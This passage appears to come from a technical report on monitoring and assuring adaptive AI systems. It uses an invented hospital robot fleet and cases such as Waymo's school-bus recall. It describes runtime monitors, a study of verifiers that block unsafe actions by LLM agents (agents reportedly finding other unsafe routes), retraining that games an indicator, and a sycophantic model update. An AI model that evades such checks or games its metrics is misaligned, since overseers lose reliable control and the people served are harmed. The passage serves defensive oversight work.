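If the deliveries are worse, the developer has to examine the policy or the surroundings. If expectations have changed, the policy may be working as before, and the indicator's owner should check whether its threshold or definition still fits. The hospital doesn't have to accept every new expectation, but it should be open about which ones it accepts.

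A stricter standard can also reflect a real increase in risk. If the ward no longer keeps its own reserve of medicines, a 12-minute delay that was harmless in January can endanger a patient in June.

### When people stop complaining

People also adapt to poor service. A participant in the NIST workshops asked how to document "interpretive drift", in which using a system changes people's behaviour. One example is nurses who fetch medicines themselves and so drop out of the E1 indicator.

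Suppose the invented far ward needs 70 urgent medicines a week throughout a ten-week period:

| | Week 1 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent medicines needed | 70 | 70 |
| Requested from the robots | 70 | 42 |
| Delivered by robot on time | 42 | 38 |
| Fetched by nurses on foot | 0 | 28 |
| Complaints | 14 | 0 |
| E1 indicator | 60% | 90% |
| Share of all needed medicines that robots delivered on time | 60% | 54% |

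The complaints have stopped and the indicator has reached its threshold, although the robots deliver fewer medicines on time than before. Nurses have learned which requests tend to fail and no longer make them. If the retraining software uses the indicator as a target, this will count as a success, and the software may select policies that discourage nurses from making more of the difficult requests.

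To detect this, the hospital needs a count of urgent medicines that doesn't depend on the robots' logs. The pharmacy's records could provide one, because they include medicines that nurses collect themselves. Interviewers should ask about actions as well as satisfaction. "When did you last fetch a medicine yourself?" is a better question than "Are you happy with the robots?", because a nurse who has arranged her day around the failures may honestly say she is happy. New and temporary staff are particularly useful to interview, since they haven't yet learned to work around the problems.

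The hospital could also have a porter deliver urgent medicines to the far ward for one week. If nurses then request items they had stopped ordering or had been borrowing from other wards, the old figures understated what they needed.

Patients can adapt too. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, point out that people must see that a system is safe before they will trust it, and that they can lose this trust over time. A patient who finds the robots frightening may stay in bed. The robots then meet fewer people, the R2 monitor records fewer close encounters, and nobody complains about being startled. Physiotherapists who want patients to walk would probably notice first, so the hospital should ask them and count how many patients use the corridor when robots are running and when they are not.

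## What to do when a check fails

A flagged delivery may have been good. Suppose 4 of the example fleet's 400 daily deliveries are bad, and a monitor flags 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. On an average day it raises 3.6 true alarms and 19.8 false ones (5% of 396), so staff receive about 23 alarms a day, of which about 15% are true.

Good deliveries outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on the good ones produces most of the alarms. The number of alarms is also a poor guide to service quality. If the fleet made 8 bad deliveries a day instead of 4, the average would rise only from about 23 alarms to 27, and the daily count typically varies by about four through chance alone.

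### Tuning, ranking and confirming alarms

Engineers can raise the monitor's threshold for flagging a delivery. Suppose the monitor then catches 75% of bad deliveries and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Staff would get about seven alarms a day, 43% of them true, but the monitor would miss one bad delivery a day, up from two every five days.

The better setting depends on how staff respond to an alarm. The original setting produces 5.5 false alarms for every true one, so a response is worthwhile only if acting on a true alarm does more than 5.5 times as much good as acting on a false one does harm. Telephoning the ward easily meets this condition, but stopping the whole fleet almost never would.

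If staff have time for only ten calls a day, they should rank alarms by the probability that each is true multiplied by the harm if it is. Insulin with a 10% chance of being late may need a call before linen with a 60% chance. Staff should also check a few low-ranked alarms at random, because otherwise nobody would notice if the ranking was wrong.

A second check can confirm an alarm before anyone takes an expensive step. Suppose a call to the ward confirms 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones. About four alarms a day remain, and 77% of them are true, but the two checks together catch only 81% of bad deliveries. These figures assume that the checks make independent errors. If the nurse who answers reads the arrival time from the same log the monitor uses, she will confirm the monitor's mistakes. Some responses can't wait for confirmation. For example, a robot that may be too close to a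 patient should slow down immediately.

### Planting known faults

The 90% in this example has to come from somewhere. Real bad deliveries are rare, and the ones that the monitor missed are mostly unknown, so engineers can plant faults of their own:

1. Copy a recent trace that reviewers have already checked.
2. Alter some records at random so that they break the rule, for example by deleting a handover or moving it six minutes later.
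3. Run the monitor on the copy. Count how many planted faults it flags and how many good deliveries it flags by mistake.
4. Repeat the test whenever the monitor, the format of the events or the route policy changes.

If the monitor flags 45 of 50 planted faults, its estimated detection rate is 90%, but the true rate could be from about 78% to 97%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate exceeds 90%, the monitor would have to flag 29 out of 29. Staff can also use the estimate to judge roughly how many faults they aren't seeing. If they confirm 18 bad deliveries in a week and the monitor catches 90%, about 20 probably occurred.

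All of this assumes planted faults are as hard to detect as real ones. Engineers tend to plant the faults they had in mind when they wrote the monitor, so old incidents and complaints are a better source of faults to plant.

A copied trace tests only the program, so the hospital also needs occasional drills to test the people. For example, it could set off an alarm at three in the morning to see whether anyone answers and knows what to do. For R2, engineers can push a dummy into a robot's path in a closed corridor.

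### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | In the invented hospital | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | One case does little harm, but a pattern would matter | Linen arrives a minute late | Nobody reads the record |
| Alert a person | Someone can judge the case or act in time | The pharmacy learns that a medicine is stuck | Too many alerts |
| Block the action | It hasn't happened yet, and leaving it undone is safe | A drawer stays locked until a nurse identifies herself | The task stays unfinished |
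| Switch to a fallback | A simpler, checked behaviour exists | Robots keep to fixed routes at 0.5 m/s | Service slows down |
| Reverse the adaptation | The latest change is the likely cause, and the old version still suits the building | Monday's policy returns | Monday's faults return too |
| Stop adapting | New versions keep failing, or nobody knows why one failed | The current policy stays for a week | The fleet can't adjust to a closed corridor |
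| Withdraw the system | Serious harm is possible and nothing narrower controls it | Porters make all deliveries | Patients wait longer |
| Revise the requirement | The people who rely on it agree that it measures the wrong thing | Linen gets a longer limit than medicine | The revision hides a real failure |

Many failures call for a combination of these responses. The best available option is often to take a quick partial measure and then a slower, complete one, as OpenAI did when it changed ChatGPT's instructions before withdrawing the sycophantic update.

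Reversing an adaptation carries risks and may not fix the problem. If deliveries are late because a lift has closed, they will still be late under the previous policy. Robots will be in the middle of deliveries, so the reversal, like the original change, must apply to the whole fleet or not at all. Retraining the next night on much the same logs may also produce the same bad policy again, so the developer usually has to pause adaptation as well, at least until someone understands the cause.

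Withdrawal can be partial. The hospital could take robots off one ward, or off urgent medicines, and leave the rest running. In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing internal use of a model built for long-running tasks and later restoring it. Anyone planning such a pause should write down the conditions for resuming use in advance, since the pressure to resume will grow the longer the pause lasts.

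### Repairing the system or changing the agreement

If the fleet breaks R3 because it loses requests, the developer has to repair the fleet. But the far ward's deliveries were late even though the fleet met every stated requirement, so the hospital needs either a new requirement or a new agreement with the people affected. It could write the E1 indicator and its threshold into the contract, or agree that a porter carries the far ward's urgent medicines and the robots carry everything else. Nurses have to take part in that agreement, because managers can't decide for them what they are able to rely on.

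Sometimes the failed requirement is itself wrong, as with the late linen. But revising a requirement just after a failure is the easiest way to silence an alarm. One safeguard is to show stakeholders a few example traces, including the failed one with its date and outcome removed, and ask whether they would accept the service described. If they wouldn't accept it, the requirement should stay.

Software has to act alone when a person would be too slow, for instance to brake. The hospital should limit these automatic responses to ones that staff can easily undo. A nurse on duty can stop a robot or call a porter. A manager responsible for patient care should decide whether to withdraw the fleet. The developer should give technical advice but not make that decision, because it has a commercial interest in treating alarms as false. Anyone may stop a robot that looks dangerous, but only a named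 person who knows why it was stopped should return it to service. Changes to a requirement need the consent of the people who rely on it.

### The Simplex architecture

Sifakis and Harel's trusted monitor, which transfers control from an untrusted system to a trusted one, follows Simplex, a design that Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. In Simplex, an unverified controller normally runs the system, a simple verified controller is the backup, and switching logic selects between them. Engineers need to verify only the simple controller and the switching logic. This makes the design attractive for adaptive systems, because the unverified controller can change every night without affecting that verification.

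The system must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent the violation. Suppose a robot is driving at its top speed of 0.9 m/s while a person walks towards it at 1.4 m/s. The switching logic runs every 0.1 seconds, and the simple controller brakes at 1 m/s². R2 limits the robot to 0.5 m/s once the person is within 1 m.

1. The robot may travel for 0.1 seconds before the next check, which is 0.09 m.
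2. Braking from 0.9 to 0.5 m/s takes 0.4 seconds and (0.9² − 0.5²)/2, or 0.28 m.
3. In those 0.5 seconds the person covers 0.70 m.

The gap shrinks by 1.07 m in total, so the simple controller must take over when the person is still 2.07 m away to keep the gap from falling below 1 m.

If a person steps out of a doorway 0.8 m ahead, neither controller has time to react. To satisfy R2, the robot must already be going at 0.5 m/s when it passes the door, so the switching logic must account for people the sensors can't yet see. Engineers also need a stricter condition for switching back than for switching over, or the robot may alternate between the two controllers several times a second.

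Simplex works only if there is a simple, safe behaviour to switch to. For a delivery robot this usually means slowing down or stopping, but a stopped robot in a hospital can block a bed on its way to the operating theatre or delay urgent medicine. An aircraft can't stop in the air. The problem is harder still for an agent built on a language model. If it halts after taking a customer's payment but before making the booking, the customer is worse off than if it had never started, and no short, verified program can finish every task people may give such an agent. Designers can make individual steps reversible or arrange for a person to take over. For some tasks neither will be good enough, and those tasks shouldn't be given to an agent.

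### Enforcing SLEEC rules on a robot

Ethical and social rules often call for a different action rather than a stop. De Sanctis and colleagues built software called SLEEC@run.time to enforce their nine rules for the robot that assists patients with diabetes. It forms a separate layer around the robot's own control software and works in a loop:

1. A monitor turns sensor data into the conditions that the rules use. A room at 26 °C or more, for example, counts as "too warm".
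2. An enforcer passes any changed condition to a formal model of the rules, which works out what the robot must do.
3. An executor translates that obligation, such as "alert the nurse", into tasks. The robot carries them out ahead of whatever it had planned.

Before people load new rules into the model, analysis software looks for rules that can never apply and for contradictions, such as an obligation to open and close a door at the same time.

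In 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, the software always selected the expected obligation. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. The formal model accounted for 1.68 milliseconds of the average. In further tests with artificial rule sets, the model's computing time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses (default rules and exceptions). The nine rules contain only 23 clauses, and the model took around 300 milliseconds or less for many sets of about 300.

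These tests provide little evidence that a robot can recognise a tired or unwell patient, because test software supplied the conditions directly. De Sanctis and colleagues demonstrated only the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot. That prototype doesn't yet implement time limits, which the full rule set needs for obligations such as waking a patient within five minutes or else alerting a nurse. The four experts who reviewed the rules were all academics who had published on SLEEC methods, and none took part as a patient or nurse.

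The tests behind the perfect score also couldn't reveal a mistake in interpreting the rules, because the expected answers followed the same interpretation as the model. The word "unless" in the exercise rule is ambiguous. The formal version considers an exception only if every earlier exception also applies, so the patient with the painful knee gets the next exercise.

For example, under the mealtime rule, the robot by default reminds a patient to eat if they aren't ready, with three exceptions, in this order: if the patient is asleep, it wakes them gently; if they are in REM sleep, it lets them sleep and informs the nurse; if they are at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), it alerts the nurse. Under the formal reading, a patient who is awake and at risk of hypoglycaemia gets only a reminder to eat. The software would pass every test of this rule, but a nurse who saw this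 example would probably object immediately.

### The verifier tax

An agent whose action has been blocked still has a task to finish. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, studied how often agents built on language models then finish it properly. Their main measure is the safe success rate:

safe success rate = (tasks completed correctly and without any violation) / (all tasks)

A monitor can't score well on this measure by blocking everything, because an unfinished task counts as a failure. But harmless and harmful failures count the same, so anyone using the measure should also count the violations in unfinished tasks.

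The agents handled 165 tasks from τ-bench, in which simulated customers of an airline and an online shop make requests. Each agent used one of two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B. In the simplest of three designs, the agent acted directly. In the other two, the same model also planned each step and checked each proposed action, using general principles in one design and the company's rules in the other. The checker, or verifier, returned each rejected proposal with the reason for rejecting it. After three rejections in one turn, the software carried out the last proposal anyway, which happened in 28 of 1,980 runs.

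Each cell below gives the share of tasks completed, followed by the safe success rate.

| Model and tasks | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with company rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

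The verifier blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but the safe success rate was below 5% in 11 of the 12 settings. With a verifier, the agents also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) as they did without one.

These results don't show that blocking made the agents fail. Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and for GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks the verifier raised it from 0.7% to about 5%. Runs with a rejection but no technical error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. Success fell to 7.7% only in runs with both. Dantas and colleagues attribute the low safe success to agents finding other unsafe routes, but that can't explain why it was also low without a verifier.

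The 94% figure (94.1% before rounding) is also hard to interpret. It comes from one model on the shop tasks, and Sah and colleagues define it as a share of rule-breaking proposals but elsewhere describe it as a share of runs. Their separate audit found that this model used information without a proper source in 93.7% of its shop runs, which suggests that the verifier missed many of the violations the audit counted.

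Dantas and colleagues point out that the finding rests on a single study and needs independent replication, and they give it their lowest grade of certainty. Larger models may recover better from a rejection. The study suggests that a verifier should propose a safe next step as well as reject the unsafe one, which is sensible whatever the exact numbers turn out to be. In one successful run, the verifier rejected a change to a booking because the agent hadn't confirmed the customer's identity. The agent asked for the missing details and then completed the change.

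### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its red stop signals. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars had long had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars that had stopped for a bus then calculated that they were obstructing it, and moved on. Waymo had not changed the feature itself, so a check confined to the changed software could easily have missed the fault.

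Several groups noticed Waymo cars passing stopped school buses at about the same time. Waymo's monitoring recorded an incident on 22 September, which its engineers later identified as the first known case. That month an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of another, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded the violations. These cameras were valuable because they didn't depend on the cars' perception, and a car that fails to recognise a bus's signals is unlikely to log a violation.

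Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such incidents. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and between 5 and 17 November it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages. The filing doesn't mention going back to the release before August, which might have been quicker but would also have undone the other changes made since then.

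Austin's school district asked Waymo for a partial withdrawal, with no operation while pupils were being picked up and dropped off. In November, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's safety board compared the incidents with how often human drivers pass school buses, and on 2 December it decided on a recall. The filing lists 12 police citations and no collisions. The recall did not change the cars, because every affected car already had the new software, but it put the defect on the public record, as reporting duties are meant to do.

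The district reported five more violations in November after Waymo had announced its software changes, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes another on 19 December, in which a car slowed but didn't stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January the district had counted 23 violations and was still asking Waymo to stay away during school runs.

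At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car in Austin on 12 January stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. Handing a doubtful case to a person was a reasonable fallback, but the car could already have stayed safely where it was. The system would have been safer if a single mistaken answer hadn't been enough to make the car proceed.

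Waymo had validated its correction before installing it, but such a check can miss rare failures. Its safety chief told a local station that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week. If one encounter in 2,000 went wrong (a made-up rate), a test of 300 encounters would reveal no failures 86% of the time. Waymo also believed that its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses. That may be true on average, but the district expected every car to stay stopped while children were boarding.

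On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the correction was complete. NHTSA also wants to find out what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but because citations depend on cameras, police and schools being open, it is weaker evidence than a count of all encounters with school buses and how many went wrong.

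## Keeping the assurance case up to date

After every repair and every night's retraining, someone has to decide again whether the invented fleet is fit for use. An assurance case sets out the reasons for that decision as claims about the system, evidence for them, and arguments connecting the two. A case whose main claim is about safety is usually called a *safety case*. The definition quoted in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* ties a case to a given application in a given environment, so a case for robots in one hospital doesn't cover robots in another.

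Many engineers draw these cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The diagram starts with one main claim, splits it into smaller claims, and ends each branch in a piece of evidence. It also records assumptions and context. In an example from the same paper, the claim that a heating system's software is safe depends on three others: the control function is safe, the monitoring function is safe, and the two are independent. If they were not independent, a single fault could disable both.

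### A small case for the hospital robots

The main claim for the invented fleet could be that "the fleet is acceptable for deliveries in this hospital with the route policy installed last night." The supporting argument is that the fleet meets its requirements and people's expectations, and that the assumptions behind the evidence hold.

| Claim | Evidence | Live measurement that would overturn it | After a retraining |
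|---|---|---|---|
| The fleet meets R1 | Simulation of recent requests | The day's 21st late delivery | Run the simulation again |
| The fleet meets R2 | Proof for the speed limiter, tests of the sensors | A confirmed speed above 0.5 m/s with a person within 1 m | Keep, if the limiter and sensors are the same |
| The fleet meets R3 | Proof for the alert timer | A request still open after 15 minutes without an alert | Keep the proof, check the alert addresses |
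| Nurses can rely on urgent medicines (E1) | Daily indicator, interviews | An indicator below 90% on any ward, or pharmacy records of nurses fetching medicines themselves | Relabel as evidence about earlier policies |
| Robots don't startle patients or force them aside (E2) | Observation in corridors, conversations with patients | More reports from patients than the wards have agreed to accept | Relabel as evidence about earlier policies |
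| A lift is always available (A1) | The lifts' status | The first time a robot finds no lift free | Keep |

On the day of the 16 late deliveries to the far ward, the claim about R1 would still have held, but the claim about E1 would have failed, and so would the main claim. If the developer had built the case from the contract alone, it would have contained no claim about E1.

The third column follows an idea by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, described in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026). For each claim, engineers list what could challenge it in operation, then monitor for that counter-evidence. The 2026 method also gives each claim a numerical confidence, which can rise or fall as evidence arrives.

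### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, makes this link between claims and measurements compulsory. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), the standard requires safety performance indicators to detect from operational data that a protection planned at design time may not be working. Each indicator compares a measured value with a threshold and ties the result to one claim in the safety case. If the comparison fails, the claim is false, as Philip Koopman explains in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021).

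Staff can discover that a claim in the assurance case is false before anyone is hurt. Suppose the invented case includes the claim that the robots' sensors detect at least 99.9% of people who come within 1 m. Staff compare the logs with video of 2,000 such encounters and find nine people whom the sensors missed. If the claim were true, nine or more misses would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such samples. The robots may have hit nobody, because the people stepped aside or the robots happened to be moving slowly, but the claim is still false, and the proof for R2 depends on it.

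Many useful measurements are not safety performance indicators. Battery use per delivery matters to the hospital's budget, but no safety claim depends on it.

When samples are small, a ward can miss a threshold by chance. As calculated earlier, a ward with 10 urgent requests a day misses the 90% threshold about one day in twelve even if each medicine has a 95% chance of being on time. If the hospital had ten such wards, at least one would miss it on 59% of days, and the case would fail on those days through chance alone. The hospital could instead investigate whenever a ward falls below 90%, but overturn the claim only when three or more of a ward's 10 urgent medicines are late. Across ten wards, chance would then overturn the claim on about 11% of days, and the far ward's four late medicines would still overturn it.

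A threshold also depends on the measurements that engineers used to set it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a change in the incoming data may invalidate those measurements even if the system remains safe.

### ENTRUST: a case with gaps to fill

ENTRUST is a method for building a self-adaptive system and its assurance case together. Engineers write part of the case before release, and software completes it after each adaptation. The method has seven stages:

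1. Engineers model the system, its surroundings and the controller that will adapt it. They leave values that nobody can know yet as blanks.
2. They verify the controller's model. For example, they check that it can never get stuck and that any plan it makes is eventually carried out.
3. They put these results into a standard argument for self-adaptive systems. The argument still has gaps for evidence that only operation can supply.
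4. They assemble the controller from the verified models.
5. They install the system, preferably in a fail-safe state.
6. In operation, the controller fills the blanks in the models with measured values, recalculates whether the requirements hold, and changes the configuration if necessary. It uses the probabilistic models described earlier.
7. Software puts the new results into the gaps, which completes the case for the current configuration, and stores that version.

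Auditors can therefore read the current assurance case and all the previous ones. If humans supervise the system, an operator can also read the case for a major change before approving the change.

The first case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that measures properties of the sea such as salinity. In every 10 metres, it must take at least 20 accurate measurements, and its sensors must use at most 120 joules. Among the configurations that satisfy both limits, the controller picks the one with the best balance of energy and speed. If it finds none within two seconds, the vehicle stops.

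The vehicle can switch on its three sensors in seven combinations and travel at 21 speeds, which gives 147 configurations. The vehicle began with the second and third sensors on, at 2.8 m/s. When the third sensor slowed from four measurements a second to one, the controller switched to the first and second sensors at 3.2 m/s. Checking all 147 configurations took less than 1.5 seconds. If the vehicle had kept its original configuration, it would have taken only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres, and only seven when both sensors in use slowed.

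After this change, the software added new evidence for the measurement, energy and cost requirements. It left the emergency stop evidence from the second stage unchanged, because the verification at that stage covered every configuration.

The second study used a currency-trading system with six online services, such as market data and price analysis. The system could choose between two suppliers for each service, giving 64 configurations. At least 90% of its runs had to finish successfully, and the services' total response time had to be at most five seconds per run. If it couldn't find a suitable configuration within two seconds, it placed no orders. When one supplier of market data fell from 97.6% to 90% reliability, the controller switched to the other, which was 99.5% reliable. This higher reliability let it use a faster but slightly less reliable supplier for a different service. Checking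 the configurations took less than two seconds.

Computing time grows exponentially with the number of sensors or suppliers, so this version of ENTRUST suits systems with up to a few hundred configurations. The changes in both studies were simulated, and the research groups that developed the method also evaluated it.

The main claim in an ENTRUST case, that the requirements hold at all times, is too strong. After a sensor slows down, the controller may need up to two seconds to react. At 5 m/s, the highest speed considered, the vehicle travels 10 metres in that time and may take too few measurements.

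ENTRUST also assumes that the requirements are correct and leaves their justification to other parts of the assurance process. The resulting assurance case therefore addresses verification, and would cover E1 only if someone had made E1 a requirement.

The method suits a retrained route policy less well than a choice among 147 known configurations. The software can supply the missing evidence for R1 by running a simulation overnight, but the evidence for R4 requires a day of deliveries. Until then, the hospital would be running the fleet with an incomplete assurance case, and someone should decide openly whether that is acceptable.

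### Steering by the case, and arguing about it

*AC-ROS* (2020) takes an assurance case as an input to adaptation, whereas ENTRUST produces one as a result of it. AC-ROS works with the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of programs for building robots. While the robot is running, the software reads a GSN case and uses it to manage adaptation so that the robot continues to meet its requirements. Its developers tested it on EvoRally, a one-fifth-scale autonomous vehicle.

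This prevents the common problem of engineers writing a case to get approval and then forgetting it. But any mistake in the case can then carry over into the robot's behaviour. Steering by the E1 indicator would have the same drawback as training on it, so assessors would need some evidence not used by the adaptation software.

*Validation Framework for Assuring Adaptive and Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), a report for the Systems Engineering Research Center in the United States, holds that validation calls for argument rather than proof because it concerns stakeholders' preferences and involves predictions about conditions that engineers only partly understand. The report uses a scheme by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which a *warrant* is the reason why the premises support a claim. For example, a simulation's past accuracy is a warrant for believing its latest prediction.

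The framework assigns each warrant a probability of being suitable in the current situation and calculates how likely the claims are. It can then estimate whether more evidence is worth collecting. The report's worked example concerns a physical test to settle a conflict between a simulation and an expert who distrusts it.

The invented hospital could have the same conflict. A simulation predicts that a new policy will serve the far ward well, but the head porter thinks the simulation ignores linen trolleys. Suppose the hospital estimates a 60% chance that the simulation is a suitable guide. The policy has a 95% chance of being good if the simulation is suitable, and a 50% chance if it isn't. The overall chance that the policy is good is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%.

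Suppose also that using a good policy gains 10 points, using a bad one loses 40, and keeping the old one gains nothing. Installing the new policy without a trial has an expected value of 0.77 × 10 − 0.23 × 40, or −1.5 points, so the hospital would do better to keep the old one. If a trial could reliably show whether the new policy is good, the hospital could install only a good one, for an expected value of 0.77 × 10, or 7.7 points. The trial is worth running if it loses fewer than 7.7 points.

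All these numbers are made up, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the hospital trusted the simulation at 80% instead of 60%, installing the policy at once would be worth 3 points. The manager and the porter can at least use the calculation to see which estimate they need to discuss.

### The work of keeping a case current

In *OntoGSN*, Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025) warn that assurance cases take substantial effort to maintain and create false confidence when badly managed. They store a case as a graph that software can search. In the invented hospital, an engineer who hears about a lift closure could then search the graph for claims that depend on A1 instead of reading the whole document.

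ReASSURE, a method described in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), finds the parts of a case that an update or a persistent alarm affects. Engineers label evidence in advance with the effort needed to produce it again, which helps them decide what to renew first. For the fleet, a simulation takes a few hours of computing, while new interviews on every ward would take weeks. *Security Assurance for Adaptive System*, by researchers at the University of Tulsa, adds a second adaptation loop that changes the system's security assurance cases, while the first loop changes the system itself.

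*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists these limits of automation: an overload of live evidence, the difficulty of revising arguments automatically when behaviour changes, and a lack of common standards. Revising an argument is harder than replacing a number in it. For example, if the developer lets robots carry blood samples as well as medicines, new figures for the existing claims won't help, because the case has no claim about samples.

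### What the law asks for after release

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 72*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. The data may come from the organisations that use a system or from other sources, and must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements. The provider's plan for this monitoring is part of the system's technical documentation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*.

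This mainly checks the Act's own requirements, on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. It checks expectations indirectly, for instance when a hospital's complaints reveal a risk the provider had missed.

Article 43 of the Act requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes compliance before release, when a system undergoes a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning after release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them. If the Act classed the invented fleet as high-risk, the developer would have a strong reason to describe the nightly retraining and its limits before release, because each retraining could otherwise raise the question of a new assessment.

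The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

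Providers of AI in some products that already fall under EU safety law may have to monitor compliance before the requirements themselves apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the monitoring duty in Article 72 as applicable to this AI since 2 August 2026. This order is odd enough that a provider should check the consolidated law rather than rely on a summary.

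In the United States, the maker of a medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes future changes and how the maker will test them. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, changes consistent with the plan don't need a new submission, but a significant change outside it does. The maker sets the test criteria in advance, so the tests cover requirements. They cover the expectations of patients and nurses only if someone has written those expectations into the criteria.

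International vehicle rules deal with monitoring and changes separately. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents in the field. Under UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, they must assess whether an update affects anything the vehicle's approval covers, and return to the approval authority if it does. Both regulations concern stated requirements. The update rule depends on manufacturers foreseeing what an update will affect, which can be difficult. Waymo's cars, for example, began passing school buses after a change to a different part of their software.

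TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, a proposal for Britain, ties monitoring more closely to the assurance case. Authorities would use safety performance indicators to assess whether vehicles on the road comply with the safety case the manufacturer submitted for approval, and would compare the results with conventional driving. They could then impose new requirements or update the approval, so poor results could reopen it even if the manufacturer had changed nothing.

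### Can a system certify itself?

One objection is that no independent party judges an assurance case like the invented fleet's. The fleet's developer trains the policy, writes most of the monitors and supplies most of the evidence. With a method such as ENTRUST, software would even complete the argument for its own latest change.

The usual definition of certification supports this objection. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines it as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations, and adds that this is a legal rather than a scientific assessment. By this definition, a system can't certify itself, however good its checks are.

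In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues use "self-certification" in a narrower sense. An outside body first certifies the system, which then checks that it stays within the bounds of that certificate but is not expected to recertify itself. If it is about to leave those bounds, it should keep the problem from getting worse. Engineers turn the bounds in the safety case into monitors, at first by hand, because safety cases are long and informal.

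In their example, an unmanned aircraft must send its flight status to the ground at least once a second. According to its description of itself, the antenna works if and only if the aircraft can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, the monitor infers that the aircraft can't send and reports a violation. The aircraft then looks for another way to continue, and makes an emergency landing if there is none.

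The monitor's conclusion doesn't follow, since an antenna that can send but not receive also counts as "not working". Fisher and colleagues allow for this, because the aircraft then examines which function has failed. But the example shows how a system can reach a wrong verdict because of a small error in its description of itself, one that the system would miss but an outside reader might notice.

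Defenders of self-checking also point out that a monitor is usually much simpler than the system it watches, so an independent team can verify it. Tavčar and colleagues want such a team to approve the system's self-validation capability before release. ENTRUST's stored versions let an auditor reconstruct the assumptions behind each change the software made.

These replies work fairly well for R2. An outside body can approve the limit, the monitor and the fallback once, and the robot can then check itself many times a second, which no human assessor could do. The replies are much weaker for E1 and E2, because an independent body can approve the wrong bounds. The fleet would then be certified and the robots would stay within those bounds, even as the nurses went back to fetching medicines on foot.

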